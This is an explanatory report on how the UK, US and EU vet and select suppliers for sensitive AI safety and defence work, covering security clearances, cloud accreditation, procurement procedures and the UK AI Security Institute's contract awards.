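# Limiting Safety-Critical AI Work to a Few Vetted Developers

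## What does it mean to limit AI work to a vetted few?

A government wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, so it commissions test questions whose correct answers would help such a person. Before anyone runs the test, officials have to decide who may see the questions.

Governments usually deal with this by giving such work only to suppliers that have passed security checks. A supplier is any organisation that does the work, whether a company that builds models, a testing firm, a university group, or an integrator that fits other companies' products together. Those that pass the checks form the vetted pool. The biological case is real. In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a notice to the market, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, on behalf of the government body that tests advanced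 models. DSIT invited companies to discuss research and testing worth about £19.5 million over three years, in fields that included chemistry, biology and cyber misuse, and warned them that they would hold sensitive government material.

### The work at issue

Four kinds of AI work raise the problem, and they put different things at risk.

One example is supplying models to classified networks, the closed computer systems where armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their secrets. Eight American companies agreed in 2026 to do this for the Pentagon, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The models are installed where the secrets are kept, and some of the people who install and maintain them work there too.

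Another is evaluation for dangerous capabilities. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. At least three things need guarding: the questions, the graded answers, and often the model itself, since a model that will answer anything is hazardous even without the test questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its newest agreements allow testing in classified environments.

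Some safety research also depends on secret threat information. A team training a model to refuse dangerous chemistry requests would do better if it knew which steps slow weapon-makers down, but the agencies that know this don't publish it. Finally, some work secures the AI systems that governments already run, such as protecting the model's files from theft or looking for ways to trick the model into giving up documents. Anyone who does this work well ends up with a list of the systems' weak points.

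### Three gates

A supplier may need three separate approvals, for its people, its organisation and its computer systems. If the biological questions are SECRET, the microbiologist who writes them needs a personnel clearance, and the company that stores them in its own building needs a facility clearance. The machine that feeds them to the model needs accreditation, which is official approval to run at that level of secrecy.

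**Personnel clearance.** In Britain, the authority responsible for a post decides what clearance it requires. The lightest check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which employers carry out themselves, covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. The British government's guidance *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024, sets out more thorough levels. Security Check (SC) adds a questionnaire, spent convictions, credit history and a search of the Security Service's records. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a full review of the person's finances, a long interview and enquiries with referees. The decision to grant clearance may lie with the department concerned, a shared security unit, or UK Security Vetting, the main government provider of clearances. According to UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, interviewers ask about loyalty,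 honesty, family, drugs, money, foreign travel and general political views. The vetting does not assess professional skill, and UK Security Vetting warns that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability.

The American system is broadly similar. An employer can start the clearance process for its own staff, but a government body called the Cognizant Security Agency makes the decision, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. The agency applies national guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign ties, debts and criminal conduct.

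The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles **facility clearance** for Pentagon work. The governing federal regulation, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a company to have a legitimate need for the information. The company must also be an American entity located in the United States, with a record of lawful conduct and cleared people in its key management and security posts. It must not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree that the government finds unacceptable, but the rule does not require it to be competent at the work.

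In Britain each department clears its own suppliers, and the Industry Security Assurance Centre clears those for defence contracts. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires, among other things, that at least half the board be British nationals who live in the UK. An adviser then reviews the site, its management and its procedures. The ministry also mentions checks with outside bodies on a supplier's "professional competence and reliability", but the eligibility criteria cover need, registration and directors, and the adviser's review covers security. A laboratory with a poor method for testing AI models could therefore satisfy both the criteria and the review. A companion scheme covers how firms manage the security of their own staff, but the UK government (2021) notes in its guide that the scheme does not assess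 the overall maturity of a firm's personnel security.

Britain and the United States require company clearance at different points. The British clearance is for firms that hold secret material on their own premises. During early talks, a firm without it can send individually cleared staff to look at secrets inside a government building. Under the American rule, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information anywhere until the company has been found eligible, and it needs further approval to store the material. Even a lead contractor whose subcontractors do all the secret work needs the clearance.

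British suppliers may tell only officials and other cleared suppliers that they are cleared, because wider disclosure could attract spies to their sites. Outsiders therefore cannot easily count Britain's cleared suppliers.

**Accreditation.** The Pentagon's procedure for cloud services, which is how most organisations now run large models, comes from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT arm. For sensitive work the usual route has these steps:

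1. Some part of the department sponsors the service.
2. An independent assessor tests it against a long list of security controls.
3. DISA reviews the results, and its authorising official signs a provisional authorisation.
4. The office that wants to use the service has its own official accept the remaining risk and issue an authority to operate.

The authorisation covers one service, not the company's other products. A developer that runs its model on another company's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security controls, but the model service still needs its own authorisation. The assessors examine things like access, separation and monitoring. They do not judge whether the model's answers are good or whether a test run on the system measures what it is meant to measure.

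There is little public guidance on the British equivalent. The Ministry of Defence includes cyber controls when it assesses a supplier. Its page on the *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, updated in April 2026, refers firms that already have accredited systems to CyDR, the ministry's cyber defence and risk team.

### Levels of secrecy

Britain classifies material as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and the clearance required depends on the tier. The baseline check is enough for OFFICIAL. Security Check (SC) clearance gives regular, unsupervised access to SECRET and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET, and Developed Vetting (DV) gives regular access to TOP SECRET. Facility clearance starts at SECRET, or at CONFIDENTIAL for material from foreign partners.

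The Ministry of Defence points out that OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is part of the OFFICIAL tier, not a separate one. In the opening case, DSIT used this marking in its 2025 notice for the material its testing suppliers would hold. At that level a firm doesn't need a facility clearance, and its staff don't automatically need national security vetting, though a department can ask for more in a particular post. DSIT did require bidders to meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government standard for protection against common internet attacks. So a good deal of work that sounds secret may have fairly light security requirements for suppliers.

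The United States also uses SECRET and TOP SECRET. For cloud services, the Pentagon adds a scale of Impact Levels, which skips the numbers 1 and 3.

| Impact Level | Information it covers | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified information | Approval under FedRAMP, the civilian government's cloud security programme |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law protects but which is not secret | A sponsor and a Pentagon provisional authorisation |
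| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | The same, against a stricter set of controls |
| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | The same again, plus facility and personnel clearances and infrastructure kept apart from the supplier's other systems |
| 7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive national security information | Rules outside DISA's guide, which stops at SECRET |

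DISA leaves Level 7 undefined, and the description in the table is DefenseScoop's. The eight companies' agreements cover Levels 6 and 7.

### A vetting rule and a cap

All of the gates above are vetting rules, which admit anyone who passes, even if that means forty firms. A cap limits how many firms are admitted, regardless of how many pass. Under a cap of six, a seventh firm is excluded however good its security and staff are.

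People often treat a vetting rule and a cap on the number of developers as the same policy, but they need different defences. An official defending a vetting rule has to show that unvetted firms would be a danger, while defending a cap means showing that one more firm, fully vetted, would do more harm than good. The case for a cap is much harder to make, and evidence that unvetted firms are dangerous doesn't support it.

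In practice, though, a vetting rule can cap the number of developers even if nobody chose to set a cap. Suppose a ministry announces that any laboratory with a facility clearance may test models for biological risk. Twelve laboratories in the country could do the job well, and three of them already hold clearance from defence contracts. Of the other nine, four decide that a secure room and a separate network would cost too much for a contract they may not win. The remaining five want to go ahead, but each needs a sponsor, and the ministry only has enough staff to sponsor two. Clearing those two takes nine months, but the work starts in six, so only the three laboratories that already had clearance can take part at the start.

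Three of the twelve laboratories are eligible, though no official chose that number. Removing one obstacle would not necessarily enlarge the pool. If the ministry sponsored all five, the pool would still be three because this contract starts too soon. A three-month delay alone would raise it to five. Doing both would raise it to eight, provided that the extra cases went through as quickly. The last four laboratories would become eligible only if somebody paid their costs.

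These obstacles are real, though the numbers are made up. An American company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government buyer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and DCSA then checks that the company has a legitimate need to see secrets for a classified contract, according to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*. British suppliers can't request clearance either. The British process is free, but the supplier pays for any changes its site needs. DCSA declines to give applicants a timeline, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, another guide for employers on the same job board. At Impact Level 6, only companies already under contract to a federal department may provide a service at all. A newcomer whose most likely sponsor is a cleared contractor may also depend on a company that would rather have it as a subcontractor than as a rival.

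Both governments also have rules that help firms without clearance compete. In Britain a firm can bid for a defence contract without clearance, though it must have clearance before it is awarded the contract, and the Ministry of Defence forbids its buyers to favour cleared firms when they draw up a shortlist. In the United States a sponsor may put a firm forward for clearance as early as the bidding stage. These rules help least when the tender papers are secret and bidders must keep them on their own premises, because a British firm then needs at least a provisional clearance before it can read them.

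It is therefore hard to tell from a pool's size what limited it. The Pentagon's pool of eight companies could reflect a deliberate limit, slow approvals, or the fact that few companies make frontier models and the computing systems behind them. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies' systems had yet been authorised to run on classified networks, which suggests that choosing the companies and clearing their systems were separate steps.

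The best short argument for a small pool is that a leak can't be undone. Each additional organisation that holds the biological questions, or a model stripped of its safeguards, gives foreign intelligence services another target and adds employees who might make a mistake. The Ministry of Defence counts widespread loss of life among the possible results of compromised secrets. A buyer can also watch five suppliers more closely than fifty. The best short argument against a small pool is that vetting selects for trustworthiness, but the work also needs skill. If the person who would have spotted a dangerous capability works at a firm without a sponsor, the government gets a secure test that misses the danger, and it doesn't find out. A small pool also leaves the buyer exposed when a supplier fails or walks away. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that "it's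 irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", after a dispute with the only company whose frontier models were then in use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

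## How do governments narrow the pool of suppliers?

Public bodies normally can't choose their suppliers as freely as private companies can. Procurement law in the United States, Britain and the European Union makes competition the default. The buyer advertises what it needs, suppliers make offers, and the buyer chooses by criteria it announced in advance. But officials can also deal with fewer firms, using methods that range from open competitions with security conditions to contracts the public may never hear about.

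The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes "full and open competition" the American default. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying, implements the Act. An older edition of its *Part 6--Competition Requirements* defines the phrase to mean that all responsible sources may compete. A responsible source is, roughly, a firm that can do the work, has an acceptable record and is legally eligible for the contract. An agency can therefore require a clearance and still hold a full and open competition.

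The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first issued interim replacement text that nearly every agency adopted without waiting for formal rulemaking. It began proposing permanent rules in June 2026 and had started eight of twelve rulemakings by September, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). In November, an official at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) said the rewrite was still "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Agencies therefore work mostly from the interim text, whose competition rules are in Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul*.

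Britain's rules are in the *Procurement Act 2023*. Its main provisions took effect on 24 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Practical guidance on direct awards under the Procurement Act 2023*. Most of the Act's duties apply only to contracts above a threshold value, which the 2024 version of its schedules set at £138,760 for most central government purchases. The Act replaced, among other things, the regulations through which Britain had applied Directive 2009/81/EC, the EU law on defence and sensitive security purchases. That directive still applies in the EU, and it also covers civilian security work that involves classified information.

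### Open competition with security conditions

In the earlier example, a ministry wants laboratories to test AI models for biological risk. In an open competition, it publishes a notice and the tender documents, and all twelve capable laboratories may bid, although only three hold facility clearance. The ministry scores the bids, picks the best one, checks that the laboratory meets the security conditions and signs the contract. Only the security conditions narrow the pool. All twelve laboratories have a chance if they may get clearance after bidding, but only three do if they need it on the day they bid.

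American agencies may use sealed bids, which are judged on price, only if they don't need to talk to the bidders and expect more than one bid. Model testing rarely meets those conditions, so an agency would normally ask for competitive proposals and weigh quality as well as price. For basic and applied research, a broad agency announcement also counts as a competitive method. The agency publishes a research problem, anyone may propose an approach, and scientific reviewers judge the proposals. This suits safety research because the agency can fund several ideas without specifying an approach in advance.

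The British equivalent is the open procedure, a single round with no limit on who may bid. The buyer may set conditions of participation, such as relevant experience or a clearance, but these must be a proportionate way to ensure that the supplier has the legal and financial capacity, or the technical ability, to do the work. The EU directive has no open procedure. Buyers using the directive check firms before sending out the tender documents.

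Security conditions can exclude many suppliers from an open competition. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause for purchases of large language models. The draft banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities. This would have excluded any supplier that had built its product on a foreign model, without officials having to draw up a shortlist. Industry objected to the draft's breadth and GSA dropped the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, focuses on how suppliers handle government data.

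Firms that think a condition is unfair can challenge it. In the United States they can protest to the agency, the Court of Federal Claims or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. They have to object to the terms of a competition before bids are due. A prompt protest to GAO usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days, though the agency can override the freeze if the work is urgent. The FAR rewrite leaves the core of this system in place, according to National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026).

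In Britain a supplier can sue, normally within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of the problem. The buyer must wait at least eight working days after the award notice before signing the contract, a pause called the standstill. If a supplier sues and notifies the buyer during the standstill, the buyer can't sign until the case ends or a court allows it. EU countries have their own courts or review bodies and a standstill of at least ten days.

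Governments normally publish a notice of the competition and a notice of the award, but neither has to contain much. Under the proposed American rules, an award notice on the government's contracts website would only have to describe the purchase and give the contracting office, supplier, amount and date. Agencies could also stop publicly announcing contracts above $5.5 million separately. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) warns that rival firms would then have less information when deciding whether to protest. EU buyers may withhold details of an award if publishing them would harm defence or security interests.

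The main practical objection to open competition is the time it takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* cites a GAO study of Pentagon purchases in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The average time from solicitation to award was 31 days for all competitive contracts but 322 days for high-value ones. An AI developer may release several new models in 322 days, so officials who want a model tested before its release have a reason to look for a faster way to award contracts, even if they don't want to exclude anyone.

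### A shortlist of invited bidders

With a shortlist, the buyer caps the number of bidders directly. It usually works like this:

1. The buyer publishes a notice with its selection criteria and the number of firms it plans to invite.
2. Interested firms send evidence of their ability and security arrangements, but no price.
3. The buyer rejects firms that fail the minimum conditions and ranks the others.
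4. It invites the highest-ranked firms to bid and gives them the sensitive documents.
5. It negotiates with them, if the procedure allows this, and awards the contract.

If the ministry invites four laboratories, only four learn exactly what it wants to test.

The EU directive lets buyers limit bidding to invited firms through either of two procedures, without special justification. In the restricted procedure, the invited firms submit final bids, while in the negotiated procedure, the buyer can bargain with them. The notice must state objective criteria and a minimum number of candidates, which can't be lower than three. If only two firms qualify, the buyer may go ahead with them, or suspend the competition and advertise again if it thinks two are too few for real competition. The buyer may also exclude a firm as a risk to national security. The evidence for this can come from protected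 data sources, which may make it hard for the firm to contest.

Britain's version is the competitive flexible procedure, in which the buyer designs its own stages. The buyer may limit the number of suppliers overall or in particular rounds. Because the Act sets no minimum, British officials have more freedom than their EU counterparts to keep a shortlist small. The design must be proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. Squire Patton Boggs' *The New Procurement Procedures and Direct Awards* (2024) quotes government guidance that a procedure should not be "overly burdensome" for suppliers.

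American agencies seldom cap the number of initial offers, because full and open competition lets any responsible firm submit one. They can narrow the field later by negotiating only with the highest-rated bidders. The Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard may also limit the competition to a few responsible firms if only those firms can meet the need. They must justify this in writing, as they would for a contract with a single supplier.

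An agency may also exclude one firm from a competition to create or keep an alternative supplier. The agency head or a designee signs a written finding for the individual contract, and the DoD supplement to these rules requires the finding to identify the excluded firm. A Pentagon office worried about depending on a single model developer could in principle use this power to bring in a second one. The competition would have fewer bidders, but the Pentagon would end up with more suppliers. This power differs from a supply-chain risk designation, which treats the supplier itself as the danger.

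### Pre-qualified lists

A buyer that expects to commission many separate jobs can advertise a list of suppliers, check applicants once, and admit those that meet its conditions. For each job, it then awards a contract, known as a call-off, to one of the listed suppliers, either after a short competition among them or under selection rules set at the start. DSIT titled its 2025 plan for outside AI testing "commercial framework", the usual British name for one kind of supplier list.

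Under the British Act, a framework usually closes to newcomers once the buyer has set it up. It can last up to four years, or eight for defence and security, or longer if the buyer can justify it. A variant called an open framework has to readmit applicants at intervals. A dynamic market, the Act's successor to the dynamic purchasing system, stays open throughout, and the buyer may not limit the number of members. A buyer that wants to cap the number of suppliers can therefore use an ordinary framework but not a dynamic market, which only vets them. An AI testing company founded in the second year of a four-year framework may have to wait two years or work as another firm's subcontractor, whereas it could apply to a dynamic market straight away.

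EU defence buyers can use framework agreements, which normally last up to seven years. An agreement with more than one supplier must include at least three, if enough firms qualify.

In the United States, GSA's schedules serve a similar purpose. They are catalogues of contracts with terms agreed in advance, and firms can apply to join at any time. The FAR proposals of September 2026 would push agencies further towards existing contracts. Agencies would have to use government-wide contracts designated for "required use" first, unless a senior contracting official approved an exception. OMB (2026) promises that the overhaul as a whole will "strengthen competition", but this requirement could leave firms outside the designated contracts with fewer competitions to enter.

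Outsiders have the best chance to object when the buyer sets up the list. Later call-offs, the individual orders placed with listed suppliers, are harder to contest. In Britain, for example, buyers can choose whether to observe a standstill, or pause before signing the contract, for these orders. The public can see the original notice and usually an award notice for larger call-offs, but the buyer may not advertise the work publicly before placing it.

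### Multiple-award contracts

A multiple-award contract is similar to a framework, but each winner holds an actual contract with the government, usually with a small guaranteed minimum. The agency runs one large competition and signs similar contracts with several firms, leaving the quantity of work open and placing orders as needs arise. Each holder should have a fair opportunity to compete for each order above a small value. The agency can skip this step if the need is urgent, only one holder can do the job, or the order logically follows an earlier one.

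Such contracts can be huge. Setty (2026) reported in *GAO Nixes Protests Over $50B Army 'Marketplace' Solicitation* that in October 2026 GAO rejected numerous protests over a $50 billion Army "marketplace" for professional services. Firms have good reason to protest at this stage, because the general competition rules in Part 6 don't apply again to each order, and a firm that missed the original contract has no right to bid unless the agency reopens the contract. Even contract holders can usually protest to GAO about an order only if it exceeds a set value.

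Suppose the Army admits thirty firms to a contract, but only two of them can test AI models on a SECRET network. The Army then has two suppliers for that work.

### Direct award

In a direct award, the buyer gives a contract to one supplier without holding a competition. American officials call this a sole-source contract. The most important ground for awarding one is that only one responsible source can supply what the agency needs and no substitute would meet that need. An unsolicited research proposal can qualify on this ground if it contains a unique and innovative idea that the government can't get elsewhere.

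The Pentagon may also give follow-on work to the existing supplier of a highly specialised service if switching would cause unacceptable delay or duplicated costs that competition would probably not recover. A developer that has already paid for accreditation to run its AI on classified networks could argue that a replacement would have to spend the same money again. The agency then has to estimate the duplicated cost and show how it calculated the figure.

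Poor planning does not justify avoiding competition. If the ministry in the laboratory example were an American agency, it could not award a sole-source contract just because it had started clearing laboratories too late. Genuine urgency is a valid ground, but a contract awarded for that reason normally can't last more than a year.

To use most of the exceptions, the contracting officer must write a justification that cites the legal authority, shows why the exception applies, describes the search for other suppliers and lists firms that wrote to express interest. It must also say what the agency may do to remove barriers to competition next time. Under the interim FAR, the officer alone can approve contracts of up to $900,000, and larger ones need approval from progressively more senior officials. Above $90 million, or $150 million at the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard, the agency's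 senior procurement executive decides.

The June 2026 proposals would let contracting officers at those three bodies approve sole-source awards of up to $10 million, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The change follows the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Many AI testing contracts could fall below $10 million, so the officer who wants the contract could often be the only person who has to approve it. Both versions of the 2027 defence bill include further acquisition reforms, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

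British buyers can make a direct award only on grounds in the Act. Schedule 5 lists most of them, and Freshfields' *The Procurement Act 2023* highlights prototypes, a single suitable supplier, additional or repeat purchases, and extreme and unavoidable urgency. The prototype ground is especially useful for AI because it covers new goods or services that a supplier develops at the buyer's request for testing or research, which could include a new method of testing models. The Act also has new defence and security grounds, but at least one of them, paragraph 18 of Schedule 5, is limited to air and sea transport. Outside Schedule 5, a buyer can make a direct award if a competition brought no suitable bids, or if ministers have made regulations to protect life or public safety.

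In Britain, the buyer must publish a transparency notice before making a direct award, which gives other firms a chance to examine the reasons, according to Welsh Government guidance. *Guidance Direct Award* adds that the eight-day standstill applies in most cases. In the United States, the agency generally posts a notice beforehand too, and it must consider capability statements from rivals. It normally publishes the full justification within 14 days after the award, but can withhold it on national security grounds.

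The EU directive has a comparable procedure, negotiation without prior notice. Buyers can use it when, for example, a crisis makes the purchase urgent, only one supplier is possible for technical reasons, or the purchase is for certain research services. The buyer has to justify the choice in the award notice.

### Agreements outside the ordinary American rules

The Pentagon can also avoid the FAR by using an "other transaction" agreement, which is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency received this power in 1989, and Congress has expanded it since, according to *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) by MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. In *Other Transactions (OTs)*, the procurement data company GovSpend counted $18.3 billion of these agreements in fiscal 2025, or 2.3% of federal awards.

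For a prototype, the Pentagon usually publishes a problem and invites short proposals. It then chooses one or more firms and negotiates terms, including who owns the intellectual property. The law requires competition as far as practicable. It also normally requires either a significant role for a small business or a firm new to traditional defence contracting, or a contribution to the costs. If the Pentagon chose the firm competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may award the same firm the follow-on production contract, which can be much larger, without another competition.

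An other transaction doesn't have to be a private deal with a favoured supplier. For example, HigherGov, which compiles contract data, lists OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon as full and open competition. OpenAI described the agreement as a pilot with a $200 million ceiling, and the Pentagon announcement on HigherGov's page also gives $200 million, but HigherGov's own listing gives a potential value of just under $2 million.

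Some evidence suggests that these agreements widen the pool. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules and preferred quick, flexible and negotiated agreements. He studied what firms want, so his findings can't establish whether more of them compete or whether the government gets better work.

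GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon doesn't track critical information about whether these agreements work as intended. Officials told GAO that they have less oversight of costs under the agreements than under standard contracts.

Rivals also have less chance to challenge these agreements. GAO will generally consider only whether the Pentagon was entitled to use an "other transaction" agreement, and the Court of Federal Claims has agreed to hear some cases and refused others. But in 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against an Army production agreement for cloud services, because the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the supplier had not finished the prototype.

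### Exemption on national-security grounds

Schedule 2 exempts a British government contract from the whole Act if the buyer determines that national security requires the exemption. A separate exemption covers work that supports intelligence activities, and the three main intelligence agencies aren't bound by the Act. Some research services intended to benefit the public are also exempt, whether or not they involve secrets.

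Once a contract is exempt, the Act doesn't require the buyer to advertise it, hold a competition or publish the award. A rival supplier can't use the Act's remedies. It could ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful and rational, but it would have to find out that the contract existed, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

EU law, as written, is stricter. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a country withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and the defence directive has a matching exclusion. But the country has to show it needs the exemption. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had given the printing of passports and other secure documents to one company without a competition. Austria argued that the information had to stay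 under its control. The court accepted that security mattered but found that Austria had not shown why a competition with confidentiality conditions would fail to protect the information. The court's reasoning could also apply to a government that wanted to exempt all of its AI testing because the test questions were secret.

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has no close equivalent. Its national-security exception allows an agency to limit the bidders if disclosing the agency's needs more widely would compromise national security. The agency still has to approach as many firms as practicable, write a justification and get it approved. The proposed rules also clarify that the agency generally has to publish an advance notice, unless the notice itself would reveal secrets.

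The interim FAR omits an important safeguard in the older *Part 6*, which barred agencies from using the national security exception (6.302-6) merely because a contract was classified or because bidders needed access to secrets. The basic test is the same, so a court might well reach the same result, but an official reading only the new text could easily think that secrecy is enough to justify using the exception.

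### Less visible ways to narrow the field

A buyer can hold a formally open competition and still end up with two bidders because of the details of the tender. Most of these details have both an innocent and a suspicious explanation.

The most obvious way governments narrow the pool is by requiring clearance at the time of bidding when only the later work is secret. This excludes firms that could have obtained clearance before the secret work began, and Britain's Ministry of Defence normally avoids it. The EU directive allows buyers to give firms extra time to get clearance, but doesn't oblige them to. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks whether a restriction is reasonably necessary for the agency's needs.

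The United States may also start vetting firms earlier for work that isn't secret. A rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would require firms to disclose foreign ownership for defence contracts above $5 million, with an exception for most commercial products and services. By bidding, a firm would confirm that its disclosures were complete and up to date, according to Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors*.

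Buyers can also demand experience of classified work. The British Act forbids them to require a previous contract with a particular public body, but they may still ask for relevant experience. Because very few bodies commission AI tests at the SECRET level, requiring two such projects could have almost the same effect as naming the body. American agencies normally have to treat a firm with no track record neutrally when they score past performance, but a minimum experience requirement can exclude it before scoring begins.

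Governments can also narrow the pool by combining work into one large contract. If a ministry combines tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, a small laboratory that is excellent at biology can't bid alone, and a large integrator can decide whether to include it. British buyers have to consider dividing a contract into lots, and must give reasons if they reasonably could but don't. A single contract has some security benefits, since one company can manage access for the whole project.

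Short deadlines also narrow the pool. British government buyers must normally give firms at least 25 days to ask to take part, but only ten if the matter is urgent. A firm with cleared staff and a bid-writing team can apply in ten days, but a university group that needs a partner, a lawyer and a secure room probably can't.

Governments can begin narrowing the pool before they publish anything. Officials often discuss their plans with industry, and for secret work they may invite only cleared companies. Those companies learn about the contract early and can influence its specification. In Britain the buyer has to prevent such talks from giving anyone an unfair advantage, and must either publish a notice about them or explain in the tender notice why it didn't. If the details are secret, officials can at least publish an unclassified summary so that other firms know work is coming.

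A specification can limit the pool to one supplier. Under the FAR, naming a brand or describing features that only one manufacturer offers prevents full and open competition, and the agency has to justify it publicly. This is easy to spot when the tender names a model, but harder when it requires a combination of context length, programming interface and security approval that only one model happens to offer.

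| Method | Typical number of bidders | Legal test | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition with security conditions | No limit, though strict conditions may leave only a few | US default; in the UK, conditions must be proportionate; not available under the EU defence directive | Notice of the competition and of the award |
| Shortlist | At least three in the EU if enough qualify; the buyer sets the number in the UK | Objective criteria in the EU; a proportionate procedure in the UK; written justification if the Pentagon limits the sources | The opening notice and the award, but often not the sensitive documents |
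| Pre-qualified list | Some or all listed suppliers; sometimes one | Fair admission to the list and compliance with its rules for call-offs | Notice of the list and usually of larger call-offs |
| Multiple-award contract | The contract holders able to do the particular job | Competition for the main contract, then a fair opportunity for each order, with exceptions | The main competition and award; less about individual orders |
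| Direct award | One | A specific ground, such as a single capable supplier or urgency | In the UK, a notice before the award; in the US, usually an advance notice and a later justification |
| Other transaction agreement (US) | From one to many | For prototypes, competition as far as practicable and conditions on who takes part or pays | Often a call for proposals and an announcement, with patchy data afterwards |
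| National-security exemption or exception | One or a few | The buyer's own determination in the UK; proof of necessity in the EU; in the US, harm from disclosing the agency's needs | Possibly nothing in the UK and EU; in the US, generally an advance notice unless it would reveal secrets |

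## How has the UK's AI Security Institute chosen its suppliers?

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, tests frontier models and studies ways to reduce their risks. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts. Since January 2024, DSIT has bought work for the Institute through an open competition, orders under existing purchasing systems, and direct awards. It has also offered grants.

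### Eighteen bidders and a confusing label

In July 2025 DSIT hired a partner to research and test what AI models can do in cyber operations and how well they can act on their own. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The winner, Eastbourne-based Rethink Priorities UK, is also a small or medium-sized organisation.

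Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20%, and social value (wider benefits such as jobs and training) for 10%. A low price therefore couldn't easily make up for weak research. If two bids were level on social value, the one that scored ten points lower on quality needed a price score 35 points higher to tie.

DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million but recorded a total of £5 million. It gave no reason for the difference and listed no options to extend the work. The higher figure may be a spending ceiling rather than a commitment.

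DSIT invited bids for this contract from the members of RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system for AI run by Crown Commercial Service, a central government purchasing body. On the official form, DSIT described the contest as an "award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition". The label is true in a narrow sense, because DSIT didn't publish a call for the competition, but readers could mistake it for a direct award. DSIT explained this better a year earlier, when it hired Deloitte to write automated chemistry and biology tests. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) includes "no opportunity notice required" beside the same label and reports four bids.

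DSIT also ticked a box stating that the purchase fell outside the procurement regulations. It ticked the same box when it hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, to provide biology tests for models that can use software tools (DSIT, 2024). That purchase really was a direct award. FutureHouse was the only bidder, and DSIT justified the choice by citing a provision of the same regulations it had said didn't apply. The number of bids and the explanation under the label are therefore much better evidence of how a supplier was chosen than the label itself.

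Seven notices for Institute work carry this label, and five record at least two bids. The exceptions are the notices for FutureHouse and SaferAI, a Paris organisation that DSIT (2025) chose directly to review the Institute's risk assessment methods. Counting all seven as direct awards would greatly overstate how often DSIT avoided competition.

The number of bids varied widely even when the purchasing system and the contract value were the same. DSIT used RM6200 for another £5 million contract, to supply participants for about 20 studies of whether AI makes people better at particular tasks and 20 to 40 studies of its other effects on people (DSIT, 2025). Only two companies bid, and the American arm of Prolific won. One study might need up to 25,000 participants, which few companies can recruit, whereas many organisations can design a test. DSIT also received two bids for a laboratory trial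 in 2024, which it bought through a different purchasing system. According to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), the trial was to compare people attempting a biology task with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert.

Advertising to everyone didn't guarantee more bids either. In August 2024, DSIT invited any supplier to bid for £950,000 of chemistry and biology work, with free access to the tender documents and a month to reply (DSIT, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). It received three bids (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). Deloitte won again, and the contract was in place by February 2025, six months after the notice. Deloitte was likely to subcontract the wet-lab studies, about 9% of the work, so a specialist laboratory could have taken part without bidding.

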